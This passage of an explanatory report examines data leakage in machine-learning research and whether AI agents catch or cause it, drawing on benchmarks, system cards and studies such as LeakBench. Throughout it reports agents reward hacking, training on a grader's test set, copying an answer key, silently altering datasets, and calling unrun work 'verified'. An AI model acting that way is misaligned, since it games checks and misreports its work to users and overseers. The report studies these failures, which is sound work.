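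Researchers have made this mistake with real gene data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, part of an online textbook, describes how Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reanalysed data with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of features. Cross-validation had given error rates close to zero, but the rates were 15% to 20% higher on samples set aside beforehand. In one case the procedure failed the shuffling test because it could reach zero error even with scrambled labels.

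Another part of that textbook, *A Case Study*, shows how someone might be led into the error. A researcher with 150 samples and about 10,000 features needed 80% accuracy, but cross-validation gave just under 60%. The researcher then selected features outside the cross-validation. That procedure can separate even random data perfectly, so the original score was the one to trust.

### How much each kind of leak adds

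Even experts disagree about which steps are safe. Hastie and colleagues allow one exception to their rule. An analyst may screen features before cross-validation if the screening ignores the outcomes, for example by keeping the features that vary most. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) dispute this in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much five leaks changed the AUC under the same conditions, using six public datasets, two artificial ones, three types of model and five random splits. For each combination of leak, dataset, model and split, Sharma ran a clean procedure and a leaky one on the same split, which gave 600 pairs. The table shows the change for each leak in percentage points, where 1 point is 0.01 AUC.

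| Leak | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated on all the data | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Choosing features on all the data | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training set | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Rescaling features using all the data | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

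The last two had little effect because they don't use the outcomes, while each of the other three lets the model learn something about the test labels. This also explains why filling in missing values distorted the results so much in the civil-war papers and hardly at all here. Sharma removed 20% of the values and replaced them with medians, whereas Muchlinski and colleagues used the outcomes to fill in more than 95% of their test set.

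An average gain of 2.42 points is more than half the gap between the hospital's network (0.70) and its old formula (0.66). The category leak added 9.79 points on one dataset and almost nothing on another, where the clean AUC was already close to 1. Its effect grew from 0.61 points with about fifty cases per category to 5.87 with about two, because each test case makes up more of a small category's average. Sharma added random features to create some of these leaks. The study did not test columns that restate the outcome, data from the future or repeated records of one person, which include several of the leaks that did the most harm in published work.

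Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, found a larger effect in a popular dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, used to predict who will leave. Many researchers balance the data by creating artificial examples of departing customers, each a blend of two similar real ones. When Roy did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, about 36% of the artificial training examples were blends that involved test customers. The F1 score, which combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose by 13.1 percentage points. Giving departing customers more weight before the split produced no such rise.

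Roy also found that eleven new customers have a blank space where their total charges should be, which anyone might notice by reading the rows. A common command turns these blanks into missing values, and analysts who then drop incomplete rows lose all eleven customers. None of the high-accuracy studies Roy surveyed mentions them.

### Luck, weak comparisons and bugs

Some results fail to hold up even without leakage, because the researchers did too few runs. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, for instance to make a simulated animal run. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm on such a task ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages were so far apart that they looked like the results of different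 algorithms. Papers in the field often averaged five runs or fewer.

A small test set can also make comparisons between models unreliable. One of the twelve civil-war papers reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than the others it was compared with. Nine of the twelve papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

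Researchers can also use chance deliberately. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 practices that can undermine a result. One is to try many seeds and report the best. In an example the paper cites, picking the best of 10,000 seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Another practice is to compare a new method with a weak baseline. Among papers claiming that machine learning beats the usual numerical methods for solving certain equations in physics, 79% did this. Leech and colleagues don't estimate how common most of the practices are. They classify 26 of the 44 as ones that could plausibly happen by accident. The other 18 are harder to blame on a forgotten check, since a researcher would usually know they were doing them.

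Ordinary programming and reporting errors are common too. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter writes that his team looked at repeating experiments from five papers for ReproHum, a project on reproducing language technology research. Every paper they reproduced had problems such as bugs, wrongly reported numbers or distorted analyses. Five papers are too few to estimate a rate, but the result didn't surprise Reiter. He argues that even well-tested commercial software has about one bug per hundred lines, and that most research code gets far less testing.

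### What reviewers and later researchers caught

All of these errors got past peer review, but we can't infer much from that about how many errors reviewers stop, because the count rarely includes papers they reject. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found the four errors in the civil-war case by reading the papers. Reviewers often don't receive the code or data, and those who do seldom have time to rerun an analysis.

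Two published critiques of the 2016 civil-war paper led Muchlinski and colleagues to release revised code, but neither critique mentioned the leak, and the revised code still contained it. One of the critics was Wang, whose own paper then reused the contaminated data. No one reported the error until Kapoor and Narayanan did in 2022. Leaks can also go unnoticed in prestigious, widely cited papers. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leak.

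The people who found the errors usually had the data, the code and a reason to be suspicious. Kapoor and Narayanan's project grew out of a graduate seminar on the limits of prediction, so they had good grounds to doubt near-perfect forecasts of civil war. Three other papers otherwise fitted their search but came without complete code and data, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not check them for errors in the same way.

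A large part of the published research was therefore done less carefully than Karpathy and Reiter recommend, so we can't assume that a human would have checked. Many of the researchers were experts in medicine or politics who were new to machine learning, and experienced engineers may well do better. But experience doesn't prevent every failure. Narayanan, a computer scientist, says on the Princeton University site that he has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

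The record also has a gap in the other direction, since it omits the mistakes that researchers caught before publication. A fair comparison would give agents and ordinary practitioners the same project and deadline, then count the errors left in each result. None of these studies includes the human half of that comparison.

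## Would a benchmark for machine learning agents reveal a skipped check?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. One early benchmark for machine learning agents gave people and agents the same project and the same deadline. But these benchmarks score the finished work without counting the errors left in it, so they reveal a skipped check only if skipping it lowers the score.

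### Three early designs

Researchers at Stanford University released MLAgentBench in 2023. Its published version has 13 tasks, from a standard image-recognition exercise to recent research problems. An agent receives data, a description and usually a working program to improve, and it succeeds if its final result is at least 10% better than that program's. The best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%.

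OpenAI built MLE-bench in 2024 from competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate model. According to Jin and colleagues, the benchmark splits each competition's original training data into a new training set and a hidden test set. It scores the agent's predictions on the hidden set and compares the score with those of the human competitors. In a large competition, a medal requires finishing in roughly the top tenth.

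The rise in the medal rate to over 60% by early 2026 is hard to interpret because some systems search the web while they work and may find the winners' own accounts of the competition they are attempting. The leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly over such concerns, so it has no comparable figure for late 2026. An agent that copies a winner's solution also gets credit for checks the winner made. Even lessons from other competitions can raise scores substantially. Jin and colleagues gave an agent lessons they had collected from 148 competitions, and its normalized score on 12 others from the same domains more than doubled, although they had chosen the 148 so that none could have drawn on the 12.

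METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. Each task has a starting solution that scores 0 and a strong reference solution that scores 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

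### Which omissions cost points?

Suppose the readmission project became a benchmark task with the outcomes of 7,500 test patients hidden from the agent. The agent picks fifty diagnosis codes using all the rows it has, including its validation rows, and then measures an AUC of 0.74 on the validation rows. A simpler model without the codes gets 0.71. The agent submits the first model, which scores 0.69 on the hidden patients. The simpler model would have scored 0.71, so the leak lowered the agent's score by 0.02, but nobody could tell this from the 0.69 alone.

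The follow-up appointment dates would have the opposite effect. If the benchmark's builders made the hidden test set by splitting the hospital's table, the dates would be filled in there too, and an agent that used them would score higher than one that asked when clerks record the dates and then dropped the column.

For other checks, the benchmark's builders have already done the work or removed the need for it.

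| Check | What the benchmark supplies | Does skipping the check cost points? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features without the validation outcomes | Hidden test outcomes | Yes, if the leak makes the agent submit a worse model |
| Ask when each column got its value | A prepared table and nobody to ask | No, and a leaked column may gain points |
| Read raw examples | Data that other people have already used | Only if the remaining faults hurt this model |
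| Choose a metric that suits the purpose | A fixed metric | No |
| Find a fair baseline | A starting program or human scores | No |
| Fit one small batch | Nothing | Yes, if the code has a fault that lowers the score |
| Repeat with new seeds | Usually one score per submission | Sometimes, if the agent picks a lucky model over a better one |
| Remove components one at a time | Nothing | Rarely, since a useless component may do no harm |

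Even when skipping a check lowers an agent's score, the drop may be too small to detect. Suppose 5% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions contain a fault that only one check catches, and that an agent that misses the fault loses a medal half the time. An agent that never makes the check then loses about two medals. If the agent has a 60% chance of a medal in every competition, its total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four medals. Checks also take time, which an agent with a deadline could use for another attempt to raise the score.

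### Task scores and staff judgments at Anthropic

Anthropic has published both kinds of evidence about the same models in its system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes automated research tasks with thresholds expressed in hours of human work. In one task, the model made a piece of code 399 times faster; a 300-fold speedup corresponds to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic writes that the model passed the top human thresholds on all the tasks, but a table in the same card shows that it passed 77.2% of the complex tests in a compiler-writing task, below the required 90%.

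Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In its survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its harness. The weaknesses they reported included verification, taste, managing ambiguous week-long tasks and "epistemics", roughly how well the model's beliefs follow the evidence.

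Two of the card's examples involve informal checks. In one, the model reported that a training run had finished. When the user doubted this, the model found it had mistaken the target amount of training for the amount completed. The loss was also too high for a finished run. In the other, the model had been speeding up some code and went on to run about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. It recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, though it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. A benchmark that keeps the best measurement would reward rerunning the same code until a lucky time appears.

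The automated tasks also produced two cases of reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In a task about training a small language model quickly, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test set and trained on it. Anthropic caught both cases by checking the run logs and excluded the affected attempts. People reviewed every attempt with a top score.

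The staff judgment is limited evidence because eighteen people is a small sample and Anthropic was judging its own model against its own safety threshold. But external testers saw similar weaknesses. They gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine learning problem that required five key insights. It found four, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers reported that it missed the fifth because it tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, combined with a tight time limit. Skipped checks may well have lowered the model's score here, but the testers had to read its logs to learn about them.

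Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 again reports that the model passed all but one of the thresholds, and Anthropic no longer relied on the tasks for its decision. Instead, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. For example, it called a rebuilt revenue report "verified end-to-end" after checking the code without running it, and the report failed as soon as the user ran it. These counts are rough, since Anthropic used Claude to find and group the problems.

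By September, Anthropic had stopped running the automated tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes milder weaknesses than some earlier models had, but the model still often presented guesses it could easily have checked as facts and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic had also built CoBench, in which a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. This is much closer to the investigation behind informal checks. Even so, the scores did not match the staff's impressions, as Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 but staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

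METR also tested Mythos 5.1. The model did much better than earlier public models in a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, but it performed below expert level on the two evaluations that needed the most judgment. METR suspected that feedback in much real research is sparser and more expensive than in a typical benchmark. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found that the model had again improved substantially on verifiable tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

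### Scoring what an agent has learned

Some newer benchmarks test whether an agent understands its results. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can predict what each change to a program will do. Each task has four or six options that can be switched on or off, giving 16 or 64 versions of the program. The researchers ran every version beforehand. The agent reads the code, sees the scores with every option off and with every option on, and may request a limited number of further scores, such as eight. It must then predict the score of every version.

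The main measure, "recovery", scores how well the agent predicts the effect of switching on one option while the others stay fixed. Four options give 4 × 2³ = 32 such effects. Recovery is 1 − *E*/*A*, or zero if that is negative, where *E* is the average error in the predicted effects and *A* is the average size of the true effects. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that no option has any effect scores 0.

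These effects often depend on the other options. In one document search task, recording only whether a word occurs, instead of how often, raises the search score by 0.160. But if another option already reduces the weight of repeated words, the same change lowers the score by 0.084. An agent that tried the change once could easily draw the wrong general lesson. In 24 of the benchmark's 36 task conditions, at least one option can either raise or lower the score by more than 5% of the range of scores.

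A program can find the best version without identifying why it is best. After requesting eight scores, a simple statistical method with no language model chose the best version on 15 of 22 datasets. In 13 of those 15 cases, its estimate of at least one effect was off by more than 10% of the range. The agent DeepSeek Flash found the best version in 7 of 18 runs but estimated every effect within that tolerance in only one.

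Agents did better in a later test on 12 datasets. Flash had a recovery of 0.816, against 0.669 for a standard statistical method using the same measurements. DeepSeek Pro, another model from the same developer, scored 0.691, against 0.692 for the statistical method, partly because one of its 12 runs delivered nothing and counted as zero.

Ning and colleagues also found that agents failed to use what they had noticed. In eight runs, agents correctly identified which settings could make no difference, such as the width of a filter that is switched off, but still submitted tables that predicted different scores for versions that behaved identically. These tables had a recovery of 0.338, compared with 0.507 for a method that respected the rules. An agent that notes the strange appointment dates and trains on them anyway makes a similar mistake. When the researchers changed how agents submitted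 their answers, seven of eight tables were consistent with the rules, so the harness may have caused part of the problem.

The study covers only two models, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, warn that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date. WhatWorkedBench also gives agents little reason to make many informal checks. The data are already prepared, and because the seeds are fixed, an agent learns nothing new by repeating a run. A correct table earns the same score however the agent produced it. Ning and colleagues mention a draft benchmark, petri-bench, whose scoring also checks the experimental procedure behind an answer.

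### The case for scores

Scores are faster to produce than staff judgments. A computer can rerun all 1,248 program versions in WhatWorkedBench's records in about two minutes. An agent also can't improve a hidden test score by writing a persuasive report, as it might with a staff judgment.

People can repeat a scored test when they find a fault in it. Anthropic discovered that its language-model training task had been running on different types of processor, so the measured speedups depended partly on which type each run got. It then retested its recent models on a single type. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose 46%, from 34.77 to 50.67. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 32.64, so Anthropic checked its logs and found that the model typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements.

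A staff judgment is harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic concedes that the basis for its verdict on Mythos Preview is "inherently difficult" to explain to others. Its employees' impressions could also be too favourable. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind.

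A benchmark can also include a trap that lowers an agent's score if it skips a particular check. In one of Anthropic's biology tasks, models predict whether variants of a virus's protein shell will package their genetic cargo. Some versions of the task include training data that could mislead a model. Earlier models did worse with these data, while Mythos 5 stayed accurate, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

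The builders of a readmission benchmark could do something similar by filling in the appointment dates for the training patients and leaving them blank for the hidden ones. An agent that relied on the dates would lose points. But the builders would have to think of the fault first, and most of the bugs engineers described to Shankar and colleagues were one-offs.

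## Do agents keep test information out of training?

The fifty diagnosis codes and the appointment dates would both leak outcomes into the readmission model, but through different mistakes. An agent that uses its validation rows to help pick the codes has made a programming error. An agent that trains on the appointment dates may have programmed everything correctly but missed a flaw in the table someone gave it. An agent might also find a file of test outcomes and knowingly train on it. Researchers call all three leakage, so a claim such as "agents leak test data" can be true of one behaviour and false of the other two.

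### An invented task with a ceiling on the score

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, let test labels into training. Each system can take a research idea through experiments to a finished paper without human help. The researchers needed a task that no language model already had in its training data. A model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the answers to a public dataset, which would make a high score hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues likewise treat this kind of contamination as separate from leakage in the code an agent writes.

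In the task that Luo and colleagues invented, each example is a string of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts a string only when it meets all of several conditions, for instance that it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and it has an even number of squares. The systems received 20,000 strings for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and had to develop a program that predicts whether the rule accepts a string.

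The researchers then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, changing "accept" to "reject" and vice versa. In some runs they flipped labels only in the validation and test sets, and in others they flipped them in the training set too. They didn't tell the systems about the flips, but gave them a "best known" accuracy of 80% or 70%, which was really the highest score a program could be expected to reach without cheating.

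To see why, suppose a program applies the true rule correctly to a share *a* of the strings, and a share *η* of the test labels is wrong at random. The program agrees with the recorded label when it is right about an unflipped string or wrong about a flipped one. Its expected measured accuracy is therefore

*a*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *a*)*η* = *η* + *a*(1 − 2*η*).

This rises with *a* and reaches 1 − *η* when *a* = 1. With a fifth of the labels flipped, even a program that applies the rule perfectly scores 80%. Nothing in the strings or the training data shows which test labels the researchers flipped, so a program can score well above 80% on these data only if the test labels influenced it.

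One of Agent Laboratory's runs matched the formula's prediction. The training labels were clean, and the program reached 99.64% on them. With *a* = 0.9964 and *η* = 0.2, the formula gives 79.8%, and the program scored 79.79% on the test set. It had learned the rule almost perfectly, but even the exact rule would miss a fifth of the test cases.

Luo and colleagues report 20 runs of each system. Only one of Agent Laboratory's runs exceeded the 70% ceiling, scoring 71%. When the researchers read the code, they found that the system had used only part of the supplied data. A score one point over the ceiling is unremarkable on a small test set. With 500 strings, for example, chance alone would move a perfect program's accuracy by about two percentage points.

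Five of The AI Scientist's runs exceeded the limit, some by a wide margin. Three reported 100% and one 97.48%. Here too the researchers found no use of the test labels. In these five runs the system had cut down the supplied datasets or made up new ones. Labels the system generated itself would presumably have no flips, so the limit would no longer apply.

Luo and colleagues concluded that "neither system peeks at the test data". But both systems sometimes changed the data without disclosing it, which is serious in its own right. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two runs and didn't mention it in either paper, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left out such changes too. In one of the two runs, Agent Laboratory invented a dataset, with a note in the log that this would make training or prototyping faster. That run scored 66%, below the 70% limit, so comparing the score with the limit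 didn't reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues suspect that feedback inside the systems favours quick routes to a good score without enforcing the procedure the user asked for.

Some accounts of this study report the opposite result. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published three months later, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data, and the written summary of the talk repeats this. The tables in the paper support the paper's own statement. Its closing section may have added to the confusion by listing data leakage among the failures for which the study found evidence. Both systems do, however, select on the test score. The step that chooses which experiment to develop or report sees the test scores and favours high ones, which makes the reported result too high even if no test label ever enters training.

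The 80% ceiling is better evidence against a leak for some runs than for others. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 55%, barely above guessing, so a leak can have added little to their scores. A score of 73.7% is ambiguous, because it could come from a program that applies the rule correctly to nearly 90% of strings or from a weaker program that had memorised some of the test labels. For the runs in the middle, the conclusion therefore depends more on the researchers' reading of code and logs than on the scores.

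The task also left few ways for test data to leak into training by accident. The researchers had already split the data, and the strings had no missing values to fill in and no patients who might appear in two sets. The instructions were to train on one set and tune on another, and they described the test labels as withheld. The result is good evidence that these two systems followed an explicit rule about a ready-made split, but it doesn't show how they would have handled the hospital's table.

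### Mistakes in ordinary data science code

Results from more varied projects are less reassuring. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more elaborate harnesses didn't eliminate these failures.

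These findings come from two short summaries written by language models, which give no rates for particular models or harnesses. The summaries also don't separate leakage from the other failures, so "most" could mean many poorly designed validation sets and far fewer leaks.

One of the summaries also reports that leakage was associated with higher accuracy. The explanation depends on how accuracy was measured. If each agent measured its own, a leak would directly raise the accuracy it reported. Sharma found the same effect in paired runs, where the three leaks that used the outcomes each added about two percentage points of AUC on average. If accuracy was measured on a hidden test set, the association would point to leaks in the data themselves, like the appointment dates, since leaks in an agent's own code rarely raise its score on a hidden test set.

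The link between leaks and high accuracy could also come from differences between tasks. A task with a hundred columns may be easier to predict than one with five, and it has more columns that could leak. Comparing solutions across tasks can't separate the effect of leaks from the effect of having more columns, as Sharma's paired runs could. Whatever the cause, a company that kept the solutions with the highest accuracy would tend to keep the ones with leaks.

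### Variables from after the prediction

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the hospital project, in which agents build models to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The main task uses invented records that resemble the front page of a Chinese hospital file. Some columns hold facts known at admission. Three others leak later information: complications that developed after admission, procedures, and length of stay. These predict death well and appear in the finished record, but nobody knows them when the patient arrives.

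Besides AUC, Bao and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. It is roughly the average share of the model's alarms that are correct as the threshold drops to catch more of the deaths. Guessing scores the same as the death rate, which is about 0.08 in the invented records. The researchers measured each model's apparent AUPRC with all the variables it had chosen, then removed the leaking variables, refitted the same model and measured its AUPRC again.

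A simple pipeline that used every column had an apparent AUPRC of 0.45, but only 0.27 without leakage. About 40% of the apparent score therefore came from information that no doctor would have at admission. The pattern was similar on real records from 12 Chinese hospitals, where only 0.52% of patients died. A small language model that wrote its own code built a classifier with an apparent AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking variables.

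Leakage inflates the AUC far less than the AUPRC. On MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records from which Bao and colleagues took 430,731 admissions, leaking variables raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUC by only 0.07. The two differ because deaths are rare, at 2% of admissions. Among 100,000 patients, 2,000 would die. If a threshold catches half of the deaths and also flags 5% of the survivors, it produces 1,000 correct alarms and 4,900 false ones, so 17% of alarms are correct. If a leaking column cuts the flagged survivors to 0.5%, there are 490 false alarms and 67% of alarms are correct. The AUC depends on the share of survivors that the model ranks too high, and at this threshold that share has fallen by only 4.5 percentage points. An engineer who watched only the AUC would therefore see a believable improvement.

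Bao and colleagues then varied the agents' instructions. The table shows how many of ten runs on the invented records used at least one leaking variable. Each instruction includes the ones above it.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the AUC as high as possible | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
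| Predict at admission and use nothing recorded later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A program will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The first instruction didn't specify when the model would make its predictions, so using length of stay may not have been a mistake. It might be legitimate for comparing hospitals' death rates after the event. Bao and colleagues partly accept this point. They describe these runs as cases of a badly specified objective and use the term "reward hacking" without implying intent.

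But an engineer with the same brief could ask when the model will run, or at least write down an assumption, and then check when each column gets its value. The September runs suggest that the newer models knew enough to apply this check. They dropped every leaking variable when given one sentence about the time of prediction, but used at least one every time without it.

In a chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking variables with either instruction, so not every model needed the sentence. The August results for the second instruction are more worrying, because DeepSeek V3 used later information in nine of ten runs after the researchers had told it not to. But the raw records of those runs no longer exist, and the researchers changed models, interfaces and parts of the harness between August and September. They therefore do not interpret the difference as progress between model generations.

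Ten runs are also too few to estimate the leak rate precisely. A model that leaks in 30% of runs would still have about a 1 in 35 chance of producing ten clean runs in a row. The researchers also labeled each variable as leaking or safe themselves, and independent clinicians have not yet checked those labels.

### Is the language model at fault, or the score?

Bao and colleagues also ran greedy forward selection, which uses no language model, on the invented records. The procedure starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one that raises the validation AUC most, stopping when no addition raises it. It selected all three leaking columns in all ten runs.

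We should expect this, because the validation patients come from the same finished records as the training patients, so their length of stay is filled in too. The score doesn't distinguish a column that predicts death from one that partly results from it. When the researchers replaced AUC with AUPRC, the procedure again chose every leaking column in all ten runs, and it added the first one after an average of 2.6 steps instead of 2.8.

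So maximising a validation score is enough to produce this kind of leakage, without any peculiarity of language models. Human researchers have made the same mistake for similar reasons. For example, the civil-war paper used the estimated length of a war to predict whether it would start.

However, the experiment doesn't show that agents leak only because they search for a high score. An agent might include length of stay simply because it was in the table. Bao and colleagues tested four local models (small enough to run on the researchers' own machines), with and without pressure to be accurate. Their choices differed from those of the greedy procedure. All eight combinations leaked, but the larger models chose fewer leaking variables, and the one with 14 billion parameters chose two.

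Unlike the greedy procedure, a language model can use what a column means. The researchers tested whether this affected its choices by renaming the columns. The greedy procedure made the same choices, since it never reads the names. The agent used the 14-billion-parameter model, with no instruction about the time of prediction. It chose a leaking column in three of five usable runs with the original names, in both usable runs with meaningless names such as "f_01", and in all three with misleading names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. The samples are very small, and several runs failed for unrelated reasons, but the results fit the idea that a clear name sometimes leads a model to leave a column out even when doing so lowers its score.

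The score creates pressure to use test information, and a language model has a way to resist it that a plain search lacks. Whether the model resists seems to depend heavily on whether someone mentions the time of prediction. LeakBench didn't test human engineers on the same vague brief, so it can't show whether they would have resisted more often.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a case of the same pressure, involving rows instead of columns. An agent had 200 training examples and access to a pool of 80 more, eight of which were slightly altered copies of validation records. The agent compared four setups, and the one that used the whole pool scored 75.00% on the validation set, against 71.67% for the baseline. The agent chose that setup and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points without saying that some of the new examples came from the validation data.

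The two percentages are consistent with a validation set of 60 cases, in which the gain would be only two extra correct answers. Eight near-copies could easily account for that. The agent had noticed that the pool enlarged the training set from 200 to 280 but didn't trace where the additions came from. When the researchers added a review step that required this, the agent found the eight copies, told the user and kept the baseline. As in LeakBench, the agent could do the check once its procedure called for it.

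### Using the answers on purpose

In Anthropic's forecasting task, Claude Mythos Preview found the grader's test set and trained on it. This is a different kind of failure from including length of stay as an input, and it is harder to excuse as an oversight, because an agent that includes length of stay may never have considered when doctors learn it.

It would also have been easy to miss. Training a forecasting model on the test set gives a very good score, and the code looks like ordinary model-fitting code. Luo and colleagues could compare a score with a known ceiling because they had added the noise to the labels themselves. For a forecasting task built on real data, nobody knows how accurate a model could be without training on the test set. Anthropic's reviewers looked at every attempt with a top score, so they would have been less likely to notice an attempt in which the same trick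 produced only a middling result.

One case can't show how often this happens. Comparing it with the symbol task also doesn't show that newer models are less honest than older ones, because the tasks, harnesses and instructions all differed. But ability probably matters, since a weaker system with the same tendency might never have found the grader's file.

An agent may come across test answers without searching for them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the answer key was in the README, the text file that introduces a project to its users. The agent copied the answers and never read the training data. Strictly speaking, no test information entered training, because the agent did not train a model. It is also less clear that the agent broke a rule, since someone had left the answers in a file that any user would open first.

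The way an agent is benchmarked can also expose it to test information. Jin and colleagues note that some agent systems draw on stores of advice from past competitions, and that the builders of these stores typically don't report whether they left out the competitions used for testing. A system that keeps its memory between tasks can have a similar problem. If the current task influenced an earlier one, the system's memory may already contain ideas from the current task. In such cases the agent may benefit from the answers while following all its instructions, and the fault lies with whoever designed the evaluation.

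Agents are therefore most reliable at keeping test information out of training when someone has already split the data and said what is off limits. The systems in the symbol task followed such a rule, and so did the newer models in LeakBench once they were given one. But DeepSeek V3 and Mythos Preview show that agents sometimes break a restriction they have reason to know about. Agents do much worse with leaks that nobody has mentioned, in columns or extra examples that look like ordinary data.

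For the readmission project, this suggests adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "The model will run on the day the patient goes home, so use nothing recorded later." A current agent would probably then drop a column called "days until readmission". The follow-up appointment date is harder to judge. Hospitals often book such appointments before a patient leaves, so an agent that knew the rule could reasonably decide from the column's name that it was safe. The agent would have to learn from this hospital's clerks that they enter the date only for patients who have already come back.

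## Do agents distrust results that look too good?

An agent that can't ask the clerks about the appointment date still gets a clue from the score. If adding the column raises the AUC from 0.70 to 0.75, an experienced engineer would suspect a mistake and look for it. That suspicion is partly based on arithmetic, because luck can only produce gains up to a certain size.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a model gets 90% of all possible cases right, and someone tests it on 1,000 of them. Its measured accuracy depends on which cases happen to be in the test. The standard deviation of that accuracy, called the standard error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. So the model will often score 89% or 91%.

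Suppose an agent builds 20 candidates, all exactly 90% accurate, and keeps the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 1.8 points, above the true value. The agent then reports about 91.8%, although none of its changes improved accuracy. The overestimate grows slowly with more attempts, to about 2.4 points for 100 candidates and 3.1 for 1,000.

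Testing every candidate on the same cases usually makes this gain smaller, because an easy set of cases raises all the scores together. Only the cases on which candidates differ can separate them. Let *d* be the share of cases that one of two candidates gets right and the other gets wrong, and let *n* be the number of test cases. The best of 20 gains about 1.87 × √(*d*/2*n*). If the candidates' errors are independent, *d* = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the gain is 1.8 points, as before. If the candidates are small variations on one program and any two differ on 4% of cases, the gain is only about 0.8 points.

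Real models share many of their errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. So *d*, the share of images on which only one of the two was right, was 0.15 instead of 0.38, which cuts the gain from luck by more than a third.

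An agent can lose this protection by reading the scores as it goes. If it fixes *k* candidates before testing any, the largest error from luck grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). Mania and colleagues explain that the error can grow as fast as √(*k*/*n*) if earlier scores influence later candidates, for instance when someone combines the models that happened to score well.

The size of a gain helps an engineer decide what to check. A one-point gain after 20 attempts may be luck, and fresh test cases would show whether it is. A ten-point gain can't be luck, so either the change works or something is broken, and repeating the test would probably give the same ten points. In the readmission project, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.01 on 7,500 validation rows. The best of 100 equally good models would gain about 0.025 by luck if their errors were independent, and less if they weren't, so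 the 0.05 gain from the appointment date needs another explanation.

### Speedups that weren't real

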